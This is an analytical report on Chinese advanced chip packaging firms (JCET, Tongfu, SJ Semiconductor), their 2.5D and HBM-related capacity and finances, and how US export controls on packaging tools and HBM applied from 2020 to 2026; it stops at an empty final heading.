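JCET Microelectronics, JCET's new plant in Jiangyin for high-end packaging, had revenue of 42.7 million yuan and a loss of 128 million yuan in the first half of 2025, according to JCET's half-year report, *江苏长电科技股份有限公司2025 年半年度报告* (2025). The plant was still introducing products and had no revenue from volume production, although JCET had announced volume production of XDFOI two and a half years earlier. JCET probably did the earlier XDFOI work on older lines, possibly including those abroad, or in small quantities.

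Chen and Qi (2026), in *营收创历史新高，百亿资本开支奠定增长动能*, a broker's summary of JCET's annual results, report that the new plant had begun volume production of high-end packages and had revenue of 204 million yuan in 2025. That means about 161 million yuan came in the second half, almost four times as much as in the first. The plant still accounted for only 0.5% of JCET's total revenue of 38.87 billion yuan.

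In April, JCET (2026) reported a much larger figure of 27 billion yuan in advanced packaging revenue for 2025, or 69% of its sales. This figure does not show how much 2.5D packaging JCET produces, because it includes wafer-level packaging, a broad category used in phones and many other products.

Computing revenue is only slightly more useful. It rose 42.6% in 2025, but that was also JCET's first full year of owning a large flash-memory packaging plant in Shanghai, bought from SanDisk's parent company, which added to its computing business. JCET (2026) reported in August that computing revenue rose another 40.4% in the first half of 2026. JCET already owned the plant in the first half of 2025, so this increase reflects stronger demand. However, computing revenue includes large flip-chip packages with no interposer, which JCET has made for over a decade.

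The size of JCET's 2.5D business remains uncertain. The clearest available measure, the revenue of JCET Microelectronics, suggests the line was starting up in 2025 and was small compared with the rest of the company. JCET planned to spend 9.98 billion yuan on fixed assets in 2026, up from a planned 8.5 billion in 2025, according to Chen and Qi, but these sums cover the whole company.

### The HBM3E offer and the Shanghai plant

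JCET presented a package for HBM3E at the Semicon China trade show in March 2026. Mujtaba, retelling a ZDNet Korea story in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock As Domestic DRAM Makers Rush*, reports a bandwidth of 960 gigabytes per second per stack and connections 20% denser than in previous generations. Over HBM3E's 1,024-bit interface, that is 7.5 gigabits per second per pin, which is faster than the HBM3 standard but well below the 9.6 gigabits that HBM3E can reach.

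It is unclear what JCET was offering. Mujtaba describes it as a packaging solution that uses "2.5D stacking", but also as DRAM. JCET does not make DRAM wafers, so 960 gigabytes per second may be the speed at which its interposer can connect to another company's memory. To build the memory stack itself, JCET would have needed DRAM dies with TSVs, which only a memory maker could supply, and CXMT had not yet begun mass production of HBM3.

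Mujtaba also reports that JCET cannot manufacture the product itself and would have to outsource it. JCET has packaged memory for more than 20 years, and in its half-year report for 2025 it claims flash stacks of 32 dies and dies as thin as 25 µm. But flash stacks normally connect their dies with wires along the edges, so making them gives no practice with the thousands of tiny solder joints in HBM. JCET named no HBM product in its August 2026 results announcement.

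In June 2026 JCET announced a new 7.8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) packaging and testing plant in Shanghai's Lin-gang area. Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* reports that the company will build it in two phases and finish the first in the second half of 2028. The second phase will depend on demand, technology and the progress of the first.

JCET set up a subsidiary with 4 billion yuan of registered capital for the project in July. It has not disclosed the plant's products or capacity, so the investment could go to 2.5D packages, other wafer-level work or both. The plant could not have added to China's output by December 2026.

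### Tongfu and AMD

Tongfu described itself in early 2024 as AMD's largest packaging and testing supplier. SemiMedia's *Tongfu becomes AMD's largest packaging and testing supplier* (2024) reports that the two companies have a long-term agreement covering PC chips and AI accelerators. AMD also became Tongfu's partner by keeping a stake in the Suzhou and Penang plants.

AMD was an early and heavy user of chiplets, which gave Tongfu plenty of practice with packages that contain several dies. But most of AMD's chiplet processors connect the dies through the package substrate, without an interposer. AMD's MI300 accelerators do use a silicon interposer, but TSMC makes it and mounts the dies. Tongfu's part in such accelerators would probably be to attach the finished module to its substrate and test it, which takes skill but does not require an interposer line.

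In *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush*, a 2026 essay that draws on Chinese industry reports, Liao says that Tongfu's Penang plant had qualified a package with several 3-nanometre dies and was bumping and testing wafers with good yields, without giving a number. Liao groups Tongfu with the companies working on 2.5D packaging and says Chinese reports regard SJ Semiconductor as one of the more mature 2.5D producers. Tongfu has also worked with CXMT on HBM samples.

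Tongfu's revenue rose 17% to 27.92 billion yuan in 2025, and its net profit rose 80% to 1.22 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Tongfu Microelectronics (002156) H2 2025 earnings summary*. The company aimed for revenue of 32.3 billion yuan in 2026 and planned to invest 9.1 billion yuan in buildings, equipment, software and research. According to Liao, it was raising money for memory packaging, car chips, wafer-level packaging, and chips for high-performance computing and communications. These figures do not separate out 2.5D work, and Tongfu's 2.5D yields are not public.

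In July 2026 Tongfu forecast a sharp rise in first-half profit and credited demand for AI and memory chips, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Tongfu*. In September DIGITIMES cautioned that recurring profits at China's listed packaging companies had grown more modestly than their headline profits. Higher profit is also weak evidence of progress in 2.5D packaging, since a shortage of ordinary packaging capacity can raise it too.

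One broker's forecast roughly indicates how much Tongfu gains from AMD's accelerators. In February 2026 Meta agreed to deploy 6,000 megawatts of AMD chips, a deal worth more than $100 billion to AMD over several years. GMT8 Press' *Yuanchung Securities* (2026) reports that Yuanta Securities responded by raising its forecast of Tongfu's 2027 profit by 5%. The small increase is consistent with Tongfu handling the last stages of assembly rather than the interposer, though other parts of the forecast could also explain why it was small.

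Tongfu depends on AMD, so it has reason to be careful about working for Huawei. Losing access to American customers or tools would cost it far more than it could expect to earn from a domestic accelerator. JCET is in a similar position, since its overseas factories had revenue of 11.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, equal to about 60% of the group's total. SJ Semiconductor had less to lose because it was already on the Entity List.

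## SJ Semiconductor's 2.5D lines, 2021 to 2026

Of the three packaging companies, SJ Semiconductor went furthest into 2.5D. Its multi-chip lines were still unfinished in 2022, but by 2024 it had about 85% of mainland China's 2.5D revenue, by one estimate, and a single customer accounted for most of its sales. Its multi-chip packaging business almost stopped growing in the first half of 2026, although the company was still adding equipment and had broken ground on two more plants.

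### The SmartPoser platforms

SJ Semiconductor sells its multi-chip packages under the SmartPoser brand and has a separate manufacturing process, or platform, for each type. The table shows the limits and stages of development the company gave in its half-year report for 2026.

| Platform | How it connects the dies | Reported limits | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartPoser-Si | Silicon interposer | About 3 reticles, 10 or more dies | Large-scale volume production |
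| SmartPoser-RDL | Organic interposer | 2 µm lines and gaps, 6 metal layers, 4 or more dies | Small trial production |
| SmartPoser-BD | Silicon bridges | 6-reticle process developed | Full flow validated |
| SmartPoser-3DIC-BP | Dies stacked with microbumps | Bumps 20 µm apart or closer | Large-scale volume production |
| SmartPoser-3DIC-HB | Dies stacked by hybrid bonding | Pads 10 µm apart or closer | Full flow validated |

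A silicon interposer of 3 reticles covers about 2,570 mm², twice the combined area of the eight dies in the original Ascend 910. TSMC's largest silicon interposers, at 3.3 reticles, are a tenth bigger. SJ Semiconductor claims it is not a technology generation behind the world's leaders in this type of package, and on size alone the claim is fair. But TSMC recommends other package types for sizes above 3.3 reticles, and SJ Semiconductor's versions of those are at an earlier stage.

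Three reticles is also a maximum interposer size. One of the company's current research projects aims to make its process for interposers of up to 2 reticles mature enough for volume production, so much of the output may be that size or smaller.

SJ Semiconductor appears to make at least some of its own silicon interposers, unlike most independent packaging companies. Its listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), lists silicon etching, vapour deposition, polishing and TSVs among the processes the company researches. The company also says it stitches several masks together without misalignment and limits warpage by adjusting how much of the interposer the dies cover.

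SJ Semiconductor's finest microbumps in volume production are 12 µm wide at a 20 µm pitch, which gives 2,500 joints per square millimetre, four times as many as JCET's 40 µm pitch. The company reports that in the last step it mounts modules larger than 50 by 50 mm on substrates, making finished packages larger than 75 by 75 mm.

The organic interposer's specifications are close to those of JCET's, with the same 2 µm lines and one more layer than JCET's standard version. SJ Semiconductor seems to treat it as a sideline. It spent 0.9 million yuan on developing the platform in the first half of 2026, compared with 100 million on silicon bridges.

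SJ Semiconductor uses bridges to get past the size limit of silicon. In the first half of 2026 it finished developing a process for a bridge package of 6 reticles, or about 5,150 mm². The company says the work met its target for this stage and gives customers a basis for bringing in products, but it did not name any.

SJ Semiconductor describes both its bridge and hybrid-bonding platforms as "full flow validated," but its list of research projects still includes electrical and reliability testing of both as goals. Its engineers have probably taken wafers through every step without finishing the tests a customer would want before ordering.

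The two 3D platforms stack working dies on top of each other. In the microbump version, the lower die needs TSVs between its transistors. These must be narrower and denser than the TSVs in an interposer, and the silicon must be thinner. In November 2025 Chen and Li, summarising SJ Semiconductor's prospectus, described its 3D work as still in research and early commercialisation. By mid-2026 the company was reporting large-scale volume production of the microbump version, without giving quantities or naming a customer.

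In its SmartPoser-Stack project, SJ Semiconductor aims to stack several thin dies with TSVs and microbumps, as HBM makers do. It is also developing tests for stacks of logic and memory. It does not describe the project as HBM, and it would need a memory maker to supply the DRAM.

SJ Semiconductor is working on both die-to-wafer and wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding, which gives 10,000 connections per square millimetre when the pads are 10 µm apart. This is the company's most expensive research project. It has a planned budget of 572 million yuan, of which 276 million had been spent by the end of June 2026. Hybrid bonding and silicon bridges together accounted for 56% of the company's project spending in the first half of 2026, and the silicon interposer for 8%.

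### Revenue and market share

SJ Semiconductor charges a fee for processing wafers that its customers supply. Its revenue is therefore a poor measure of the value of the finished accelerators, which lies mostly in the processor and the memory.

The company divides its business into three parts: bumping and wafer testing, wafer-level packaging (mainly for phones and other consumer products), and multi-chip packaging. Multi-chip packaging is mostly 2.5D, but it also includes stacked packages for phone and watch processors and for 5G antennas. In the table, the multi-chip figures up to mid-2025 are from Chen and Li, and the total revenue and profit for the same period are from the listing announcement. The 2026 figures are from the half-year report. All amounts are in millions of yuan.

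| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1,633 | 3,038 | 4,705 | 3,178 | 3,407 |
| Multi-chip revenue | 86 | 745 | 2,079 | 1,782 | 1,828 |
| Multi-chip share of revenue | 5% | 25% | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Net profit | –329 | 34 | 214 | 435 | 449 |

Multi-chip revenue grew almost ninefold in 2023 and nearly tripled in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it reached 86% of the 2024 total. The company had total revenue of 6.52 billion yuan and a net profit of 923 million yuan in 2025, according to a broker's note, *盛合晶微（688820.SH）* (2026).

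As it expanded, SJ Semiconductor spent 12.3 billion yuan on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets from January 2022 to June 2025, almost as much as its revenue of 12.6 billion yuan over the same period. In April 2026 it listed on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies and raised 5.03 billion yuan. Its shares closed up 289% on the first day, making the company worth more than JCET or Tongfu, according to 鉅亨網's *中國封測龍頭盛合晶微登陸科創板 上市首日大漲逾289%* (2026).

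SJ Semiconductor's 85% share of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024 comes from the research firm CIC (灼識咨询), whose figures Chen and Li take from the prospectus. If all of the company's multi-chip revenue that year came from 2.5D, the whole market was worth about 2.45 billion yuan and every other company together had at most 370 million. The true figures would be lower, because some of the multi-chip revenue came from phone packages. This fits JCET's disclosure that its new high-end packaging plant had total revenue of only 204 million yuan in 2025.

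The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *先進封測擴產引過剩疑慮* (2026), puts SJ Semiconductor's share of the world market for 2.5D packaging at about 8%.

### One dominant customer

SJ Semiconductor's largest customer accounted for 41% of its sales in 2022, 69% in 2023, 73% in 2024 and 74% in the first half of 2025. The top five customers together accounted for 91% in that last period. The listing announcement does not name them or specify whether the same company was the largest customer in every year.

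If it was, that customer accounted for about 91% of revenue growth between 2022 and 2024. Its purchases would have risen from about 660 million yuan to 3.46 billion, while sales to everyone else rose from 970 million to 1.25 billion.

The customer must also buy services other than 2.5D packaging. It accounted for about 2.36 billion yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025, when all multi-chip packaging brought in 1.78 billion, so it spent at least 580 million yuan on bumping, testing or wafer-level packaging. In 2022, when multi-chip revenue was only 86 million yuan, the largest customer was already spending several times that on other services.

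United Daily News identifies the customer as Huawei and says SJ Semiconductor is the main packaging supplier for Huawei's Ascend chips. SJ Semiconductor's filings do not confirm this. The identification is plausible because few Chinese chip designers could have placed such large orders in 2023, and Huawei had lost access to TSMC's packaging in 2020.

The newspaper also lists two other Chinese designers of AI chips, Hygon and Cambricon, as customers.

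SJ Semiconductor warns investors that it could make a loss if its largest customer ordered less. It says orders might fall because of the customer's own business, geopolitics or problems elsewhere in the supply chain.

### Yield and profit margins

SJ Semiconductor gives no yield or utilisation figure for any platform in its half-year discussion of technology and operations. It lists a research project to reduce contamination, stress and defects in advanced packages, with a budget of 9.7 million yuan.

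Chen and Li report that the company's overall gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 6.9% in 2022 to 31.6% in the first half of 2025. In that half-year, bumping and wafer testing had a gross margin of 43.8% and made up 31% of revenue, so the other two businesses must have had a combined margin of about 26%. Multi-chip packaging accounted for four-fifths of their sales, which makes the combined figure an indirect indication of its margin.

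That margin is weak evidence about yield. A factory that scrapped a large share of its multi-chip packages would struggle to earn it, but customers supply the processor wafers, so a spoiled package may cost the customer far more than it costs SJ Semiconductor, depending on their contract. The company also links its margins to prices, product mix and how busy its lines are, and any of these could hide a change in yield.

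### The slowdown in 2026

In the first half of 2026, multi-chip revenue grew by only 46 million yuan, or 2.6%, from a year earlier. Bumping and testing grew by 13.6% and wafer-level packaging by 10.6%.

The slowdown seems to have come late in the period. Before the listing, the company expected first-quarter revenue to be 10% to 20% higher than a year earlier. Half-year revenue rose only 7.2%, so if the first quarter was within the forecast, second-quarter revenue was between 4% lower and 5% higher than a year earlier. Second-quarter profit fell about 16%, according to United Daily News.

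SJ Semiconductor says that supplies of core materials for multi-chip packaging are tight, but it does not name the materials or estimate how much business it lost. It attributes the 2.6% increase to rising demand from high-performance computing and does not directly blame the shortage for the slow growth.

The accounts suggest that the company was not short of machines. The value of its unfinished plant and uninstalled equipment fell by 36% over the half-year, to 1.44 billion yuan, mainly because new machines went into use. Production costs rose faster than revenue, partly because of depreciation and staff for the added capacity, and the gross margin fell from 31.8% to 30.1%. This is consistent with new lines waiting for work, although some of the new machines may be for bumping.

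HBM is the most likely missing material, because CXMT had not begun mass production of HBM3 by March 2026. Package substrates are another possibility, and SJ Semiconductor refers to uncertainty in both global and Chinese supply chains.

Processor dies could also have been scarce. SJ Semiconductor warns in its listing announcement that limited advanced chipmaking capacity could reduce demand for its services. But processor wafers need bumps before their dies can go on an interposer, and the company says its bumping business grew mainly because of high-performance computing. If processor wafers had been the main bottleneck, that business should have slowed too. This isn't conclusive, because the growth could have come from server processors and other chips that don't need an interposer.

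The figures would look much the same if the largest customer had ordered less, negotiated lower fees or moved some packaging elsewhere. The company attributes its revenue growth mainly to higher sales volume, but that statement covers all three businesses. A shortage of HBM therefore fits the evidence well but is not the only explanation. A newly listed company would also benefit from this explanation, since it implies that growth will return once supplies improve.

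In May 2026, SJ Semiconductor began building a 9.8 billion yuan plant in Jiangyin, and in June it began a 10 billion yuan plant for 3D stacking in Shanghai's Lin-gang area. Together they will cost about three times the company's 2025 revenue. United Daily News reports that Chinese packaging companies plan to bring much of their new capacity into use around 2028, which has raised fears of a glut. SJ Semiconductor responded that it plans capacity around customers' forecasts and its own view of demand.

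### How many packages the planned lines could make

The company's main expansion project before these two plants was an 8.4 billion yuan development at its existing site in Jiangyin. According to Chen and Li, at full production it will add monthly capacity of 16,000 wafers for multi-chip packaging and 80,000 for bumping. Chen Rongfang and Chen Yuxi (2025) give the same capacities in *半导体材料跟踪点评*, citing a notice from the Jiangyin high-tech zone. A separate project will add capacity for 3D stacking of 4,000 wafers a month.

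The number of packages this represents depends on the size of the interposer. If the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, 21 interposers measuring 50 by 50 mm fit on it, in three rows of five with a row of three above and below. Dividing the wafer's area of about 70,700 mm² by the interposer's 2,500 mm² gives 28, but square interposers can't fill a round wafer. The table shows the same calculation for two other sizes of square interposer.

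| Interposer area | Length of side | Interposers per wafer | Monthly total from 16,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reticles (1,716 mm²) | 41 mm | 31 | 496,000 |
| 2,500 mm² | 50 mm | 21 | 336,000 |
| 6 reticles (5,148 mm²) | 72 mm | 8 | 128,000 |

These totals assume no losses, but some interposers have defects, some dies fail to join properly, and some finished packages fail their tests. If 15 of the 21 interposers on each wafer become working packages, an overall yield of about 71%, the lines would produce 240,000 packages a month. The 71% is an assumption, as SJ Semiconductor has not published the figure needed to check it.

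Actual output of AI accelerators would be lower still. The 16,000 wafers a month are for 2.5D and other types of multi-chip package, so some will go to phone and watch chips. The figure is also for the project at full production, and production lines lose time to maintenance, trial runs, product changes and late parts.

HBM is probably the tightest limit. If each package had four stacks, like the original Ascend 910, 240,000 packages a month would need 960,000 stacks. With eight DRAM dies in each stack, that is 7.7 million good dies a month, before stacking losses. Packages with eight stacks would need twice as many.

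Judging by its revenue, SJ Semiconductor was almost certainly packaging far fewer than 240,000 accelerators a month in the first half of 2026. It earned about 305 million yuan a month from multi-chip packaging, which would be only about 1,270 yuan, or less than $200, for each of 240,000 packages. The company cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that, for leading AI chips, 2.5D packaging and the related testing cost nearly as much as making the processor. Chinese fees may be lower than TSMC's, but probably not as low as $200 a package.

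The 16,000 wafers a month do not include the lines the company had before the project, so its total could be higher than the calculated figure. Some of the new capacity may already be running, because Jiangsu province has listed the project among its major developments every year since 2023.

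## What export controls restrict in packaging and stacking, 2020 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can require an export licence because of what an item is, who is buying it, or what the buyer will make with it. Until December 2024, its rules affected Chinese packaging mainly by restricting sales to particular buyers. BIS then added HBM and two types of etcher for through-silicon vias (TSVs) to its list of controlled items. It left most other packaging tools in older, looser categories, so whether they need a licence depends on the customer and often on the country they ship from.

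### The rules before December 2024

Entity List licence requirements depend on the buyer, regardless of the machine. Suppliers have needed a licence to sell an American bonder to SJ Semiconductor since December 2020, but could sell the same machine to JCET or Tongfu without one. The requirements also cover some foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools, under what BIS calls "foreign direct product" rules.

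In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences for powerful AI chips, for certain tools essential to advanced chipmaking, and for goods going to Chinese factories that made "advanced-node" chips. For DRAM, "advanced-node" meant a half-pitch (a measure of the spacing between features) of 18 nanometres or less. The listed tools did not include packaging tools. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes this approach as "calibrated and measured" and focused on "force-multiplying technologies".

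In October 2023, BIS added more chipmaking tools to its controls and tightened the limits on chips. It also told foundries to treat HBM in a product with more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. They then had to investigate whether they needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed about the product's performance. HBM itself was still not a controlled item.

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for advanced lithography and some deposition tools that September. Both governments mainly targeted tools for making transistors and the finest wiring rather than tools for packaging.

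### How the 2024 rule defines HBM

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024. It created an entry for HBM, 3A090.c, that covers any memory with a "memory bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

The HBM3 stack described earlier supplies 819 gigabytes per second from a base die of 10.8 by 9.8 mm, or about 106 mm². Its density is therefore 7.7 gigabytes per second per mm², almost four times the limit. The much older HBM2 stacks on Huawei's first Ascend 910 supplied 307 gigabytes per second from 96 mm², a density of 3.2. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. A DDR5 channel supplies 51 gigabytes per second, so its memory would have to occupy less than 26 mm² to reach the limit.

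BIS used density instead of total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The entry also covers memory that does not follow JEDEC standards, and stacks attached to a logic die that serves only as their control interface.

The rule applies to HBM made abroad with American technology, including stacks from Samsung and SK hynix. By default, BIS refuses licences for companies headquartered in China and grants them for plants in China whose owners are based elsewhere. Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024, four weeks after the announcement.

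The entry does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, provided the package's main function is processing. BIS instead applies its computing performance limits to the package, and considers those limits sufficient. This assumes that nobody would buy a weak processor just for its attached memory.

BIS also created an exception for slower HBM, with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm². American and allied suppliers can send it to a packaging plant in China without a licence if the chip's designer buys the memory directly and the finished package stays below the AI chip limits. If the packaging plant belongs to a Chinese company, it must return the finished packages to the supplier, which counts the HBM units in them. The supplier must report any unexplained discrepancy of more than 1% to BIS within 60 days. The exception would have allowed the HBM2 in the Ascend 910, but not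 HBM3.

### Which packaging tools the 2024 rule names

BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls in December 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Two of the new entries describe steps in making through-silicon vias (TSVs) and apply to every buyer in China.

The first, 3B001.c.4, covers etchers designed to cut the holes. A machine has to meet all three of these conditions:

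- it etches silicon faster than 7 µm per minute;
- the depth of its holes varies by no more than 2% across the wafer;
- it can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

BIS believes that the last condition separates advanced packaging from older uses of TSVs. But the interposer vias described earlier are 110 µm deep and 12 µm across, a depth-to-width ratio of 9.2. The entry would not cover an etcher designed for ratios no higher than that, but an etcher that could reach 10 would need a licence even if the buyer only wanted shallower holes.

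The other conditions concern productivity. At 7 µm per minute, etching a hole 110 µm deep takes about 16 minutes, and 2% of that depth is 2.2 µm. A machine that etched more slowly or less evenly could still make vias, but it would process fewer wafers and leave more variation in depth to handle during grinding.

The second entry, 3B001.c.3, covers dry etchers that expose the buried ends of the vias from the back of the wafer. It applies only to machines that can correct for uneven grinding and detect when they have reached the vias. A factory that exposes the copper with a polisher does not need this tool.

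The new and existing deposition entries mostly concern materials used inside advanced chips, such as cobalt, tungsten and molybdenum. The plating entry covers only cobalt, whereas TSVs, redistribution layers and microbumps use copper. One inspection entry covers machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers. SJ Semiconductor's 12 µm microbumps are more than 500 times that size, so inspecting them does not require such a machine.

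BIS also added design software for packages with several chips, if it supports complex 3D layouts and simulates signal loss and interference.

Die bonders stayed in an older entry, 3B991, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exports need a licence for a few countries but not for China. The entry describes programmable bonders that place dies with an accuracy finer than 10 µm and are designed for "hybrid integrated circuits". That is an old term for circuits assembled from several components and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. Another line covers machines that make many bonds in one operation, such as tape bonders. Either description could fit a modern bonder, but neither mentions thermocompression or hybrid bonding.

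The same entry includes equipment for processing the backs of wafers thinner than 100 µm, which would cover thinning HBM dies to 30–50 µm. It also includes lithography tools that print features smaller than 2.5 µm, such as the 2 µm lines of an organic interposer.

### Tools for listed buyers

The 2024 rule made these older entries matter for some customers. BIS marked 16 companies on the Entity List, nine of them newly added, with a new "Footnote 5". For these companies, the mark extends US licensing to foreign-made tools in several categories, including 3B991 and its testing counterpart, 3B992, if the tools contain a chip made with American equipment. BIS tells suppliers to presume that any chip was made this way, so in practice almost any programmable machine is covered.

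However, BIS exempted a group of allied countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, on the grounds that their governments can control the tools themselves. South Korea is outside that group but has a partial exemption. The table shows how the rules apply to a foreign-made die bonder in 3B991 exported to a Footnote 5 company.

| The bonder ships from | The supplier's headquarters | American licence |
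|---|---|---|
| Japan or the Netherlands | Japan or the Netherlands | Not needed |
| South Korea | South Korea | Not needed |
| Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan | Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan | Needed |
| Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan | Japan or the Netherlands | Not needed |
| Any country | China | Needed since January 2025 |

A Dutch company can therefore ship a bonder from a Malaysian factory without an American licence, but a Malaysian company would need one. BIS reviews applications case by case if an equivalent foreign tool is available without a licence.

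The next table shows how the December 2024 rule, as amended in January 2025, treats each main class of packaging tool. "Restricted by type" means BIS requires a licence for any buyer in China, with exemptions for some allied suppliers. "Listed buyers" means foreign-made versions need a licence only for Footnote 5 companies and certain advanced factories, again with exemptions. "Free" means no tool entry covers the machine, though an American-made version still needs a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List.

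| Tool | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Etcher for TSVs that meets all three conditions | 3B001.c.4 | Restricted by type |
| Dry etcher for exposing TSVs, with depth detection | 3B001.c.3 | Restricted by type |
| Cobalt plater | 3B001.d.1 | Restricted by type |
| Less capable dry etchers | 3B991 | Listed buyers |
| Sputtering and vapour deposition tools for copper seed layers and insulators | 3B991 | Listed buyers |
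| Lithography tool for 2 µm redistribution layers | 3B991 | Listed buyers |
| Equipment for thinning wafers below 100 µm | 3B991 | Listed buyers |
| Flip-chip, thermocompression and hybrid bonders | Probably 3B991 | Listed buyers |
| Inspection tool for defects of 21 nm or less | 3B993 | Listed buyers |
| Wafer probers and logic testers | 3B992 | Listed buyers |
| Copper plater | None | Free |
| Temporary bonder and debonder | None | Free |
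| Reflow oven, molding press and underfill dispenser | None | Free |

Some classifications depend on the individual machine's specifications. For example, the entry for chip testers excludes equipment specially designed to test memory, so it could cover a tester for processors but not one for HBM dies.

### Restrictions that depend on what the buyer makes

BIS also requires licences for goods going to Chinese factories that make advanced-node chips, whether or not the factory's owner is on the Entity List. The definition of advanced-node DRAM therefore determines whether a company such as CXMT can buy American tools for its memory lines.

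The 18-nanometre test did not cover HBM, because stacking raises memory density without shrinking the cells. In December 2024, BIS replaced it with a test met by either a cell area below 0.0019 µm² or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A stack's density is its total capacity divided by its footprint. SK hynix's HBM3 die stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, below the limit, but a stack of two would reach 0.32 and a stack of eight 1.28. Stacking can therefore make an ordinary die count as an advanced-node product.

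Six weeks later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) widened the DRAM controls by raising the cell area limit to 0.0026 µm² and lowering the density limit to 0.20 gigabits. BIS explained that it had taken the earlier figures from an industry roadmap, which did not match the dimensions of DRAM in production.

The January rule also added a third test, which covers any DRAM die with more than 3,000 TSVs. Ordinary DRAM dies have few or none, so this test identifies dies made for stacking. It applies even if the maker uses an old process and has not yet stacked anything. BIS extended the Footnote 5 rules on foreign tools to factories making advanced logic or DRAM, including those of unlisted companies.

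Whether the restrictions apply to a packaging line can also depend on its location. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, but if an advanced factory is connected to other buildings so that chip production can run across them, BIS presumes that they are all part of the factory. The restrictions would therefore normally cover a stacking line joined to an advanced DRAM plant, but not a separate plant that only mounts finished processor dies on interposers.

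Another restriction covers parts and materials for Chinese companies that develop chipmaking equipment. Until December 2024, it applied only to equipment for making the chips themselves. BIS removed that limit partly because of the risk that companies would order parts for packaging tools and use them in chipmaking tools of the same category. Suppliers may therefore need a licence to send controlled parts to a Chinese maker of testers or, probably, bonders.

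### Packaging companies and the checks on AI chips

The January 2025 rule also brought packaging companies into BIS's efforts to stop Chinese customers from ordering AI chips through intermediaries. A foundry can count the transistors on a die it makes, but if another company does the packaging, the foundry may not know how many dies the product will contain. BIS gave the example of a customer that orders a die just under the 50-billion-transistor warning level and then has a packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

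BIS's solution was to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption applies both to foundries and to independent packaging companies, which BIS calls OSATs. A company that wants to ship the chip without a licence can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer.** BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer is based in Taiwan or one of certain allied countries and agrees to supply information that the foundry reports to BIS.
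- **The foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **The packaging company.** An OSAT approved by BIS packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

The transistor limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for products without HBM, but stay at 30 billion for products with HBM.

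The first list of approved OSATs had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China are not eligible, which excludes JCET and Tongfu along with their overseas plants. Both can still package chips for approved designers, and the first list of approved designers included AMD, Tongfu's main customer. But if a designer was not approved, neither company could clear its chips on the basis of their transistor count.

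This rule restricts who can package a chip made by a foreign foundry. It does not stop SJ Semiconductor from packaging processors made in China, unless the work depends on goods covered by US rules.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies that are at least 50% owned by listed ones. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the ownership can be indirect or spread across several listed companies. The rule would stop a listed chipmaker from buying tools through an unlisted packaging subsidiary.

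That November, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. Suppliers still have to investigate new customers that share managers or technical leaders with a listed company.

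In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS now considers them case by case, on condition of adequate supply in the United States, security checks on the buyer and independent testing. The H200 contains HBM3E, so BIS could license that memory for China inside an Nvidia product while still presuming refusal for the same stacks sold separately.

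The January 2025 rule gave some chip designers easier terms, which were due to tighten on 13 April 2026. After that date, designers without approval would have had to apply for it. BIS (2026) postponed the date by more than eight months.

In November 2026, BIS tightened the checks on packaging companies as part of a rule on remote access to AI chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that foundries and OSATs now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as narrowing the ways to overcome the presumption, and says the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

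The same rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, where Tongfu has its Penang plant. Some shipments to American companies are excluded, but whether the exclusion covers a chip that AMD sends to Tongfu for packaging would depend on whom BIS regards as the final recipient. None of the changes the two law firms describe adds a packaging tool to the controls.

### Whether to restrict bonders

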